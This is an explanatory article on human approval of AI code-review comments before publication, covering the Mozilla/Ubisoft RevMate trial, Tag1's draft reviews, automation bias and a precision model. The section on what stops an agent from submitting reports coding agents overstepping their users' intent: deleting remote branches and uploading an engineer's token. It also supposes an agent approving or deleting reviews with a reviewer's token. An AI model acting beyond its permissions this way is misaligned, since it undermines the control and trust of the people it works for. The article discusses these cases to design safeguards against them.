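# Human approval of AI code review comments before they are published

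## How an AI finding becomes a published comment, and where a person can stand

Code review is the practice of having another programmer read a change before it joins a project's main code. Reviewers look for bugs, argue about design and learn how the rest of the code works. On platforms such as GitHub and GitLab, the change arrives as a pull request, a page that shows which lines the author wants to add or remove, lets other people comment on them, and has a button to merge the change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, through patches that open-source developers posted to mailing lists, to the pull request, which GitHub popularised after its launch in 2008.

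An AI reviewer is a language model, or a group of model agents, that reads a pull request and reports problems. Each problem it reports is a finding. A finding becomes a published comment once the author and others can read it on the pull request, or on the mailing list for projects that still review code there. Some tools publish their findings directly. Others have an approval gate, which holds findings until a person acts on them. Whether a gate is worth having depends mostly on how often the AI reviewer is wrong and how well the person can spot its mistakes.

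### From submission to merge

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents its own AI reviewer in enough detail to trace a pull request through it. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, a review starts when a developer opens the pull request, when new commits arrive, or when someone asks for one in a comment. Several agents read the changed lines and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their candidate findings against how the code behaves and drops the false ones. The software removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A run takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

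Nobody sees the findings before they appear on the pull request. A project can shape them in advance with a file of review instructions, which might cap minor remarks at five per review or require a line reference for any claim about the code's behaviour. But the people who write these instructions never judge a particular finding, so the instructions aren't an approval step.

The author then fixes the code, argues, or ignores the comment. On GitHub, the author can close a comment from Copilot, the platform's AI assistant, with one of three reasons ("Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect"). GitHub (2026) added this option in August. The last step is merge approval, the separate decision to accept the code. GitHub's *About reviewing pull requests* lists three kinds of review a person can submit: a plain comment, an approval, or a request for changes. A project can require approvals before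 anyone merges.

### Where a person can stand

A person can occupy any of four places in this sequence, or none:

- Before the AI reviewer runs. A reviewer reads the change unaided, notes the problems, and only then opens the list of findings. The list can't steer that first reading, at the price of a full human review.
- Between findings and publication. This is the approval gate. GitHub's draft reviews suit it well, because pending comments are visible only to their owner, who can edit them or abandon the whole review before submitting. Anthropic's tool also has a local command that delivers findings to the developer's own session. Adding a flag makes it post them to the pull request, but a developer who uses the flag has authorised publication before seeing a single finding, and the gate is gone again.
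- After publication, as the author who filters. By then everyone can read the false comments too. The author's verdict may not stick either: GitHub warns that Copilot may repeat comments on a later review even after someone has resolved or downvoted them.
- At merge approval. Here a person decides whether the code goes in, and need not rule on each comment.
- Nowhere. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The setting is a preview, off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths.

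A team can combine several of these approval points. Kamalı and colleagues propose a workflow in which the author checks the AI's work before opening the pull request, a reviewer approves suggested fixes before they reach the author, and people make the final decision on the change. Their vision paper presents a design and a research agenda but doesn't measure how well these checks work.

### Approving a comment and approving a merge

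The approval gate is easy to confuse with merge approval, since both involve a person approving something alongside an AI review. At the gate, someone decides which AI comments other people will read, while merge approval is the decision about which code ships. A team can be strict about either one and still be careless about the other.

A project can require a person to approve a merge without requiring one to approve the AI's comments. By default, Copilot's comments go straight to the pull request without a person approving them first. GitHub files them as a "Comment" review, which does not count towards required approvals, so a person still has to approve the pull request if the project requires an approval. Similarly, findings from Anthropic's reviewer neither approve nor block the pull request. A project could also have a person vet every AI comment but let merges go through automatically.

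The stakes also differ. A mistake at the gate wastes the author's time on a false comment or hides a real problem from the author, while a mistake at merge approval lets a bug into the product. When a company says that a human is in the loop of its AI review, it's worth asking whether that person approves the comments or the merge.

### Commission errors and omission errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on computerised decision aids, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. In code review, a reviewer who publishes a false finding makes a commission error, as does an author who rewrites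 sound code in response. A reviewer who overlooks a bug because the AI reviewer did not report it makes an omission error.

Skitka's experiment put 80 students through a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had an aid that prompted them, but it stayed silent on six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. Blind faith doesn't explain this very well, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events and the others to 83.68.

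In medicine, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* similarly found that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the alert software gave no alert than when they had no such software. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a literature review, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If that carries over to code review, telling the person who approves comments to be careful will not do much. It may carry over only in part, since a code reviewer has far more time per decision than a student watching four gauges.

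An approval gate can prevent commission errors, but it doesn't help find bugs that the AI reviewer missed. The person at the gate receives a list of findings and decides which to keep. If they check a false finding against the code, they can remove it before the author acts on it. To find a bug that isn't on the list, they have to read the change themselves, which is ordinary code review and which the gate does not require.

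The list of AI findings that a person is asked to approve can omit real bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 open-source pull requests, each containing a bug that developers had later confirmed. The AI reviewers were not told that a bug was there. The best of them included the known bug in its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for the best result five months earlier. In the other 28.1%, a person who saw only those five findings would not have seen the bug. The figure was lower, 64.2%, for bugs that had escaped the original human review, and performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the wider project. The benchmark measures only whether a known bug turns up, so it gives no estimate of how many of the other findings were false.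 The paper also cites a controlled study in which AI reviews changed where expert reviewers looked but did not help them find more of the severe problems.

### What a gate does to precision

The useful effect of a gate is on precision, the share of findings or published comments that are valid. Call the precision of the AI reviewer's findings p. Suppose the person at the gate passes a share t of the valid findings and a share f of the invalid ones. Out of all findings, pt are then valid and published, and (1 − p)f are invalid and published, so

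precision of published comments = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The gate also has a cost in good findings: the person discards p(1 − t) of all findings even though they were valid.

For illustration, suppose there are 100 findings, 40 of them valid, and a fairly good reviewer passes 90% of the valid findings (t = 0.9) and 20% of the invalid ones (f = 0.2). That leaves 48 published comments, 36 valid and 12 invalid. The review raises the valid share from 40% to 75% but loses four valid findings.

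The same result is easier to see in odds. Before the gate, the odds that a finding is valid are 40 to 60. The gate multiplies them by t/f, here 4.5, which gives 3 to 1. The whole improvement comes from the reviewer's ability to tell valid findings from invalid ones. If f equals t, the ratio is 1 and precision does not change. The reviewer has then removed valid and invalid comments at the same rate and delayed the rest. If f exceeds t, the gate lowers precision.

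This makes it hard to judge a gate by its acceptance rate, the share of findings that the reviewer publishes. The rate in the example is 48%, but a reviewer who picked 48 findings at random would have the same rate, and only about 19 of the published comments would be valid. Telling the two reviewers apart requires an independent check of which findings were right, including those the reviewer rejected.

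A gate also becomes less useful as AI reviewers improve. If 90 of the 100 findings are valid, the same person blocks 8 invalid findings and discards 9 valid ones, which raises precision from 90% to nearly 98%. With these values of t and f, the gate removes more valid findings than invalid ones once the AI's precision exceeds about 89%. Whether the gate is still worthwhile then depends on how much harm a missed bug does compared with a false comment, and for most software the missed bug probably does more. The gate's losses also add to the bugs the AI misses. If the AI reports 71.9% of known bugs and the person passes 90% of those reports, the author hears about roughly 65% of the known bugs.

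A gate also adds work. In the first example, the reviewer judges 100 findings and the author then judges the 48 that are published, which makes 148 judgements, whereas without a gate the author alone would judge 100. The extra work can still be worthwhile if a false comment does much more harm once it is public, for example because five people read it or a newcomer spends an afternoon following it. The gate adds the least work when the author does the approving, by running the AI reviewer privately before anyone else looks.

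### Why reviewers' time has become scarce

The best-documented case of review under this pressure comes from a mid-sized software firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a July paper from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By the end of the study period, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer carried about twice the load.

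The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share that a person approved without comment held at about 50%. Requiring human approval of every AI finding would have taken time from the same reviewers.

Other, less precise evidence supports the same conclusion. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 companies, in which the average time from submission to merge rose 49% after AI agents came into use. By March 2026, 80% of those companies used some AI review tool, but AI agents wrote only 23.3% of review comments. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents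 in June 2026. Results from public code are harder to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of largely the same dataset disagree on whether review effort rose or fell, depending on which agents and projects they include.

He and colleagues did not find that quality had suffered at the company they studied. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and authors were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues say these coarse measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories. The data are therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality when people step back from review, but they do not rule out slower damage.

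## Mozilla and Ubisoft: reviewers chose which AI comments to publish

In 2024, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the video game company Ubisoft tested an approval gate in everyday code review. Volunteers used an AI reviewer called RevMate, which showed its findings only to the person reviewing the pull request and published the ones that person accepted. *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva et al., 2024) describes the trial. Over six weeks, 59 reviewers used RevMate in 587 reviews, went through about 1,600 findings and published roughly one in thirteen.

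RevMate ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which is far less capable than today's models. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how often AI reviewers are wrong now. It offers better evidence of how people decide which AI comments to publish, because the software recorded their verdicts on individual comments, often with a reason, during their normal work.

Mozilla had reviewers approve the AI's findings before publication partly to record whether the findings were good. Castelluccio (2025), who manages Mozilla's quality tools team, explained why in *Using LLMs to support Firefox developers with code review*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM. An author who saw a finding could fix the code without clicking anything, and Mozilla would never learn whether the finding was good. So during the experiment only reviewers saw the findings. Castelluccio also said that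 Mozilla wanted to help reviewers catch more problems, not to automate reviews or speed them up.

### What RevMate left out before anyone looked

RevMate started when a reviewer opened a pull request awaiting review. It first had GPT-4o summarise the change, so that the model would work out what the code did before criticising it. One version then let the model request the definitions of functions used in the change, or more of the code around particular lines. Another looked up past review comments on similar code and added them to the prompt as examples. In both versions, the model wrote a review, and RevMate then prompted it to check the review and keep only the findings that fitted the code and suggested a change.

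The prompts included instructions to discard praise and plain description, along with remarks about documentation, error handling, tests and whether a function existed. Mozilla added many of these exclusions after seeing early output. According to Castelluccio, the model kept generating compliments about the code and requests to make sure that functions existed when developers were obviously already using them. But the instructions also excluded comments about faulty error handling, which can be a serious bug.

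Findings also had to concern lines that the change added. Castelluccio called this a hack to stop the model from recommending things that the pull request already did, and agreed that it was a limitation. If a developer broke something by deleting a safety check, RevMate could easily have failed to report it. The tool also skipped pull requests above a certain size, although Mozilla raised the limit as newer models could take in more text.

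### How the gate worked at each company

Each remaining finding appeared as a suggestion on the reviewer's usual review page. At Ubisoft it came in a box with two buttons, "add to comment" and "ignore", and the reviewer could edit the text before choosing. The first button published the finding, while the second brought up a list of reasons for ignoring it, including that it was trivial, would have been useful earlier in development, or was useful as a tip for the reviewer. The box then disappeared, and nothing from a rejected finding remained on the pull request.

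Each finding got only one verdict. A second reviewer who opened the same pull request saw only the findings that nobody had judged yet. One person's rejection therefore hid a finding from later reviewers, including any who might have known that part of the code much better.

The companies differed on whose name went on a published comment. At Mozilla, accepted comments appeared under a separate "RevMate" name, with a note saying that a machine had written them and naming the person who had approved or edited them. Castelluccio said Mozilla wanted the developers who received these comments to know where they came from. Ubisoft's reviewers published accepted comments under their own names, as they would comments they had written themselves.

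Mozilla held back accepted comments until the reviewer had judged every finding on the pull request, while Ubisoft's reviewers could publish one finding without acting on the rest. Mozilla's rule gave the researchers a complete set of verdicts, but a reviewer who wanted to publish one good finding had to judge all the others first.

| | Mozilla | Ubisoft |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 28 | 31 |
| Reviews with RevMate | 165 | 422 |
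| Findings in the acceptance rate | 418 | about 1,200 |
| Name on a published comment | RevMate | the reviewer's own |
| Verdict on every finding required before publishing | yes | no |
| Published | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Valued but not published | 14.6% | 20.5% |

Mozilla's approach seems better for accountability, since the author can see that the comment came from a model and who vouched for it. A comment under the reviewer's own name makes the reviewer responsible but can hide the model's part in it. The trial can't show how much the name on a comment affects what reviewers publish or how authors respond, because the companies also differed in their code, staff and rules about unjudged findings.

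### Why so few findings got through

The two acceptance rates are almost the same, but they measure different things. Ubisoft's 7.2% is a share of all findings, including 410 (33.7%) that a reviewer saw but gave no verdict on. Without those, the acceptance rate is about 11%. It's hard to say which figure is fairer. Some reviewers probably read a finding and thought little of it, which is effectively a rejection, but others may never have read it properly.

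Neither figure measures how many findings were correct. When Mozilla's reviewers rejected a finding, they called it incorrect about a third of the time and trivial about as often. So by their own account, most of the findings they rejected weren't wrong, just not worth sending to the author.

At FOSDEM, an audience member who had expected a much higher acceptance rate asked whether RevMate was forced to comment on everything. RevMate could return no comments, but it rarely did. Castelluccio thought this partly explained the lower rate. When the model found no real problem in a pull request, it tended to produce a trivial comment, even when the prompt told it not to.

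Many of the rejected findings were still useful. Ubisoft's *Impact of an LLM-based Code Review Assistant in practice* (2025) reports that reviewers marked 7.7% of findings as useful tips for themselves and 12.8% as something that would have helped the developer before submitting the change. Castelluccio's example of a tip was a request to make sure that a piece of code couldn't lead to a crash. The reviewer should check this rather than pass it on to the author, since checking is the reviewer's job. Less senior developers liked these tips more than senior ones did.

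The 12.8% is a bigger problem for the approval step. The findings that Ubisoft's reviewers thought would have helped the author earlier outnumbered the ones they published. When a reviewer clicked "ignore" on one of the unpublished findings, the author never heard about it unless the reviewer mentioned it some other way. RevMate could send a finding to the author only as a public review comment, so reviewers understandably published the ones that deserved public discussion. With a button for sending the author a private note, they might have passed on many of the others.

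The acceptance rate also does not capture some of RevMate's influence on reviews. Eleven Ubisoft participants said in some form that they would rather have a short pointer to a possible problem and write the comment themselves. If a reviewer ignored a finding but then wrote a better comment about the same problem, the finding would still count as rejected.

### Reviewers preferred suggestions about structure

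About four in five findings at Mozilla, and slightly more at Ubisoft, were functional, meaning they concerned what the code does. Most of the rest suggested refactoring, which changes how code is organised without changing its behaviour. Reviewers at Mozilla published 18.2% of the refactoring findings but only 4.8% of the functional ones. At Ubisoft, the rates were 18.6% and 5.2%.

This seems backwards, since most people would rather hear about a crash than about a badly organised function. According to Ubisoft, functional problems are difficult to identify from a code change, so the model makes safe, obvious remarks that reviewers don't bother to publish. Ubisoft staff examined 244 findings to see whether an author would understand what to change, and the results fit this explanation. They judged that the author would know what to change for 79% of the accepted findings, but for only 36%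 of those that reviewers had rejected as useful to someone.

Reviewers may also have approved more refactoring findings because they were easier to check. A reviewer can often judge a suggestion to split up a function from the code on screen, whereas checking a possible overflow might require reading three other files. Ubisoft's reviewers also called 25% of unpublished refactoring findings incorrect, compared with 15.6% of unpublished functional ones. If refactoring findings were easier to judge, we would expect them to get both more approvals and more firm rejections, as they did. This explanation is only a guess, but if it's right, busy reviewers will tend to favour findings that are quick to verify over those that matter most.

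This preference raised the share of refactoring comments that authors received. Going by these rates, over a third of the AI comments that Ubisoft's reviewers published were about refactoring, compared with 15.8% in a sample of 1,211 human-written comments. Most of the published AI comments were still functional, because reviewers had many more of those to choose from.

### What publishing everything would have looked like

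Mozilla's reviewers judged 418 RevMate comments and published 34. Had RevMate posted its comments directly, authors would have received all 418, about twelve times as many. Reviewers marked 61 of the 384 unpublished comments as useful in some way and saw no use for the remaining 323, or 77% of all 418.

The true number could have been higher. Olewicki and colleagues released about 3,400 findings that GPT-4o generated for Mozilla, but reviewers had evaluated only about an eighth of them.

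With this filtering, an author sees one AI comment in every five reviews instead of two or three in every review, most of them wrong or obvious. Developers who keep getting poor comments may well stop reading AI comments altogether, including the good ones. The case for some kind of filter is strong when a model makes this many poor comments.

The gate mainly moved the work of sorting the 418 findings from code authors to reviewers, who are in short supply at companies like the one He and colleagues studied. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who can recognise a bad finding faster. The author knows the change better, but the reviewer is probably more experienced and has less reason to dismiss criticism of the code.

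### How long the judging took

Only Ubisoft measured how long reviewers took. They spent a median of 43 seconds per pull request on RevMate's findings, including any editing. Castelluccio put the time at about 28 seconds for an accepted finding and 16 for a rejected one. Since Ubisoft's reviewers published about one comment for every five reviews, each published comment took very roughly three and a half minutes of judging. That seems a small amount of time for finding a real bug, but rather a lot for a suggestion to rename a variable.

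Some findings took far longer, with the slowest at around 150 seconds. Castelluccio described reviewing code that used an unfamiliar programming interface and having to search its documentation to check RevMate's claim. The claim was true, as far as he remembered, but checking it was "a long rabbit hole". False findings can take just as long to check, and a reviewer can't know in advance whether a finding is true. Mozilla planned to include the model's reasoning with each finding, which should make errors easier to spot but might also make a well-argued false finding more convincing.

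The 16 seconds for a rejection deserve some suspicion. Castelluccio said the bad findings were probably obvious, which must be true of praise or trivia. But 16 seconds isn't long enough to trace how a value moves through an unfamiliar program. If reviewers rejected any real bugs because they looked implausible at first glance, the timing data wouldn't show those mistakes.

Reviewers usually published accepted comments unedited. They edited 37 of 119 (the paper's abstract says 36), shortening 25 of them. At the time of the paper only one reviewer had made a comment longer, but Castelluccio later showed more examples. In one, the reviewer wasn't sure the finding was right but published it anyway, adding that the tool had suggested it and asking the code's author to check. This defeats much of the purpose of the approval step, because the author then has to do the checking. The reviewer was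 at least open about the doubt, so the author knew to treat the comment with caution.

Participants seem to have found the extra time acceptable. Of the 37 who answered a survey, 23 said they would keep using RevMate at least sometimes. One said reviews had become a bit slower but better. The other 22 participants didn't answer the survey, and all 59 had volunteered, so reviewers who were required to use the tool might like it less.

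### What authors did with the published comments

Ubisoft also looked at whether code authors changed their code after receiving a comment. Authors revised the same chunk, meaning the block of neighbouring changed lines that the comment was about, after 74% of published AI comments and 73% of human comments. They changed the exact line after 62.3% of AI comments and 64.3% of human ones. The AI comments led to less discussion, with 23% receiving follow-up comments, compared with 34% of human comments.

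Olewicki and colleagues conclude that accepted AI comments have the same impact as human comments. That is fair, but it tells us very little about how the AI reviewer would perform on its own. The 74% covers only the roughly 7% of findings that an experienced reviewer had already selected and sometimes rewritten. The rest were never published, so we don't know whether authors would have acted on them. The figure does suggest that reviewers mostly avoided publishing comments that authors would ignore.

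Even that conclusion is uncertain. Ubisoft's reviewers published the comments under their own names, and an author may take a colleague's comment more seriously than a bot's, particularly if that colleague has to approve the change. The measure also counts any revision to the chunk, even one that didn't address the comment, and it can miss good comments. Castelluccio showed one about a possible division by zero. The problem was real, but some tests relied on images of size zero and the developer didn't know how to fix it. The change went in as it was, and the developer planned to look into the problem later.

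*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers accepted and implemented 73.8% of the comments that a bot at the appliance maker Beko posted without human approval first. This is almost identical to the earlier figure, but the two measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that approval before posting makes no difference.

### Whether reviewers rejected real bugs

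Nobody checked which of the rejected findings described real defects. The reviewers' own labels are the only evidence, so the trial can't provide the values of t and f in the precision formula. It also didn't measure which bugs reviewers missed while working through RevMate's list.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), a later study, gives a rough idea of how much a strict approval step might discard. It compared 447 suggestions that human reviewers had made on 179 pull requests from popular Java and Python projects with ChatGPT-4 Turbo's suggestions on the same code. ChatGPT made about 2.4 times as many suggestions as the humans but found only 10% of the problems they had raised. The researchers inspected 292 of the ChatGPT suggestions that matched no human comment and judged about 40% meaningful.

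If the same share of RevMate's 418 findings at Mozilla had been meaningful, there would have been about 167 meaningful findings. The reviewers published 34 findings, so they would have held back at least 130 meaningful ones.

That estimate is probably too harsh on the reviewers. Crupi and colleagues counted a suggestion as meaningful if developers should at least consider it. Mozilla's reviewers applied a much stricter test, because they had to decide whether to show the comment to a colleague. They also knew their own project, while the researchers were judging other people's code and may have approved of suggestions that a maintainer would know were pointless. The closest equivalent in the RevMate trial is the share of findings that reviewers published or marked as useful, which was 23% at Mozilla and about 28% at Ubisoft. Both figures are still below 40%, but the gap is much smaller and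 could easily come from the different tools and projects.

The study appeared in 2026, but its model is even older than RevMate's. Crupi and colleagues also showed ChatGPT one file at a time, although it matched the human reviewers less often when given all the changed files. The 10% figure shouldn't be applied to current AI reviewers. The best tool now finds most of the known bugs in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, though that benchmark doesn't test for every improvement a person might suggest.

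Crupi and colleagues recommend AI review as an extra check after a person has read the code, and they don't expect it to save time. In the RevMate trial, the AI's findings were already there when reviewers opened the pull request, so some reviewers probably read them before the code.

### What Mozilla and Ubisoft did next

By September 2025, Ubisoft had integrated RevMate into its game productions, where developers could use it to review a colleague's code or their own. Reviewing one's own code addresses the complaint behind the 12.8%, because the author sees the findings before anyone else is involved.

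Mozilla kept experimenting, and at FOSDEM Castelluccio described a plan to store rejected findings in a database and tell the model not to produce similar ones. This should reduce trivial comments, but if reviewers wrongly rejected a certain type of bug a few times, the model would stop reporting it, and later reviewers wouldn't know that anything was missing. A second plan would help against that. Mozilla's bug tracker records which code change caused a bug, so the team could go back to changes whose bugs human reviewers had missed, write comments that would have caught them, and use those comments as examples for the model.

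In mid-2025 the tool, by then called Review Helper, was an experimental Firefox add-on that suggested comments to reviewers, and it still had only 33 users, according to Mujahid's *Review Helper*. Mozilla's *Engineering Effectiveness Newsletter* for the last quarter of 2025 mentions work to make the suggestions more accurate but gives no acceptance rate.

In 2026 Mozilla introduced a way to use Review Helper without the approval step. Mozilla's newsletter for the first quarter announced a "Request AI Review" button in Phabricator, the company's code review platform, which makes the tool analyse a change and post its findings as comments. In April, Mujahid (2026), in *New Feature*, told Firefox developers that they could also request an AI review from the command line when submitting a change, or turn it on for all their new submissions. Developers have to opt in, but the findings then go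 directly onto the page for the change, and neither announcement mentions anyone approving them first.

Mujahid recommended running the AI review while a change is still marked as work in progress, before asking a person to review it. The author then sorts through the findings first, which spares the reviewer the work that RevMate had added. The recommendation also fits the principle in Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy* that the person behind a change remains responsible for it.

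Newer models have probably raised the share of findings that reviewers would accept, but neither company appears to have published a figure that shows it. *Impact of an LLM-based Review Assistant in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of their earlier study and covers the same trial, despite its later date.

The indirect evidence is encouraging. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) quotes Mozilla's account of how AI-written security reports went from unwanted "slop" to very good within a few months. It also reproduces a statement by Firefox's chief technology officer that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities Mozilla had found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Those results come from a dedicated search for security holes in existing code, where only serious bugs are worth reporting.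 A model that is excellent at this could still annoy reviewers with trivial comments on an ordinary pull request. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* is more relevant because it covers pull requests. It reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. But that figure doesn't measure how many findings a person would have chosen to publish.

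Mozilla's new setup will also make the question harder to answer, because authors can now read a finding and fix the code without recording a verdict. Castelluccio's team had kept the findings from authors during the trial to prevent this.

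## Tag1: AI comments held as private drafts on GitHub and GitLab

Mozilla and Ubisoft built an approval step into their own review pages. GitHub and GitLab already provide most of what a team needs to add one, because both let reviewers write comments privately and publish them later. Tag1, a software consultancy specialising in the Drupal content management system, uses this feature to hold AI findings as private drafts. Its chief executive, Jeremy Andrews, described the method in *Human in the Middle* in September 2026.

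An AI agent reads the pull request and writes its findings into a draft review under the reviewer's own account, where nobody else can see them. The reviewer opens the pull request in a browser and edits, deletes or adds comments as usual. They can then ask the agent to read the edited draft and point out anything they missed or misjudged. When they press submit, the comments appear under their name.

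Andrews recommends this when a person is accountable for the review, especially when a client is paying that person to check code before it reaches a live site. Andrews thinks AI is good at reading every line of a long change but can't tell which of its twenty comments matter.

RevMate left findings unpublished if the reviewer ignored them, but submitting a draft review publishes every comment the reviewer has ignored, so a hurried reviewer publishes too many comments rather than too few.

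Tag1's method also records less than RevMate, which stored each verdict. Deleting a comment from a draft leaves no record of it, so a team that wants to know how many findings its reviewers reject has to save the agent's original output separately.

### GitHub's pending reviews

GitHub calls a draft review a pending review. Programs create one through GitHub's API, which lets software do what a person would do on the website. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the request has an optional "event" field, which tells GitHub whether to approve, request changes or comment. If the program leaves the field blank, GitHub stores the review as PENDING. A second request with the field filled in submits the review. The owner can delete the review before it is submitted, but nobody can delete it afterwards.

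This matches Andrews's description. Andrews also reports that GitHub allows each person only one pending review per pull request and rejects attempts to create a second. Andrews couldn't find this limit in the documentation, and the API page lists only a general validation error.

Andrews considers GitHub's command-line program the more dependable tool for this job, partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then shows the full text of the comments before sending them. But the command Andrews uses can't add comments to an existing draft. If the reviewer has already started one by hand, the agent needs a different tool, such as GitHub's MCP server, which gives AI agents ready-made GitHub functions. It is therefore simplest for the AI to read the code first and the reviewer to start from its list. A careful reviewer can still read the code before opening the draft, but the workflow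 doesn't require it.

Only the owner of a pending review can see it, so the reviewer couldn't open a draft made from the agent's own account. The agent therefore has to use the reviewer's token, a password-like string that lets a program act for an account. GitHub then shows the reviewer as the author of every comment, as happens at Ubisoft but not at Mozilla.

Andrews's sample code adds a disclosure line to the review: "First pass by Claude; edited by Jeremy." Disclosure is a good habit, but the program writes this line when it creates the draft, so the line is false if Jeremy submits the draft without editing it.

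### GitLab's draft notes and the Approve button

GitLab, which calls pull requests merge requests, stores each unpublished comment as a separate draft note. According to GitLab's *Draft Notes API*, only the author can see a note before it is published. The API lets users create, edit and delete notes, and publish either a single note or all of their notes on a merge request. A reviewer could use this to send one urgent comment now and keep the rest for later, whereas submitting a GitHub review publishes everything in it.

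GitLab's *Merge request reviews* explains that submitting a review publishes the comments and carries out any quick actions in them. Quick actions are short typed commands, such as one that assigns a reviewer. Anyone who submits an AI-written draft also approves any quick actions in it, so they have to check it for commands as well as mistakes.

The Approve button is a bigger risk. Since GitLab 18.6, approving a merge request with it also publishes the reviewer's pending comments. GitLab's proposal for the change, *Submit pending review comments when using "approve"*, explains that reviewers were approving changes and leaving their comments in draft, where nobody else could see them. Publishing automatically makes sense when the reviewer wrote every comment, but when an agent wrote the drafts, a reviewer who only means to approve the merge can publish a whole list of findings without having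 read it.

According to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*, if Copilot opened the pull request, it responds to the comments in a submitted review and pushes a new commit with further changes. A human author can dispute or ignore a false comment, but Copilot may act on it and change sound code. The draft is therefore the last point at which a person can stop the mistake before it affects the pull request.

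### Why Tag1 also runs a bot that posts directly

Tag1 uses drafts for only some of its AI review comments. *How Tag1 Reviews Code with AI* (Chaix, 2026) describes two tools that Chaix, an engineer at the firm, built for different situations. One of them, Comprehensive-Review, runs when a developer asks for it and produces a ranked list of findings, which it can store as a draft review. Chaix finds it most useful before opening a pull request, and Mujahid gives similar advice about Mozilla's tool.

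A tool that people start by hand misses the code of anyone who doesn't use it. The second tool, AI-PR-Review, therefore runs automatically on pull requests and posts its findings directly. It combines AI agents with conventional scanners for problems such as leaked passwords and known vulnerabilities, and it can block a merge. Andrews sees no conflict between the two approaches because the bot checks every change, while drafts are for reviews that a person signs.

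Because no person filtered the bot's findings, Chaix had to make the software filter more of them. In one case, a pull request updated a dependency, an outside package that the code relies on, to a version newer than the model's training data. The bot reported that the version didn't exist, rated the problem as high severity and requested changes, although the pull request was valid. Chaix then limited when the model could flag version problems, and the tool now also checks such claims against the package registry, the official list of released versions.

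For this kind of mistake, an automatic check is better than an approval gate. The bot can get the latest version from the registry immediately, and a reviewer who doesn't know it would have to look it up anyway. Most findings can't be checked against a registry, though, and Chaix doesn't report how often the bot is still wrong. Developers can dismiss a false finding so that the bot won't raise it again on later pushes, but only after the comment has been published.

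### What stops the agent from submitting

Andrews's sample prompt tells the agent, "Do NOT submit the review". A capable agent will nearly always comply, but the prompt can't prevent it from submitting. GitHub requires the same permission, write access to pull requests, to create, submit or delete a review, and it offers no narrower permission for drafts alone. Any agent that can write the draft can therefore publish it by filling in one more field. It could even enter "approve" in that field, which would approve the code in the reviewer's name.

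The token in Andrews's MCP example is broader still. It has GitHub's "repo" scope, which also allows changes to the code itself.

An agent could misuse this access without anyone attacking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal log in which agents took more initiative than their users intended. One deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic also warns that an agent may delete something it judges to be in the way. Hypothetically, a reviewer's half-finished notes could be in the way because GitHub allows only one pending review, and an agent with the reviewer's token would be able to delete them.

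By default, Claude Code asks the user before running commands, so the reviewer should see any attempt to submit a draft before it happens. This check works only if the reviewer reads the request and hasn't turned the prompts off. Anthropic lets users put frequently used safe commands on an allowlist to reduce the number of prompts. In Andrews's command-line version, the same GitHub command can create a draft or submit one, so allowlisting the whole command would also remove the check on publication.

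### Keeping the publishing token away from the agent

A stronger design gives the agent no way to publish. In *PR review assistant*, a how-to guide last updated in May 2026, the agent fetches the text of the change with a read-only token, writes its review to a file and stops. A person reads the file and, if satisfied, runs the command that posts it. That command uses a second token, which the agent never receives. Even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or follows someone else's, it can't post.

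The guide also recommends checking, just before posting, that the pull request hasn't changed since the agent read it. Tag1's drafts need the same check, because a draft can sit for days while the author pushes new commits, and it may then describe code that no longer exists.

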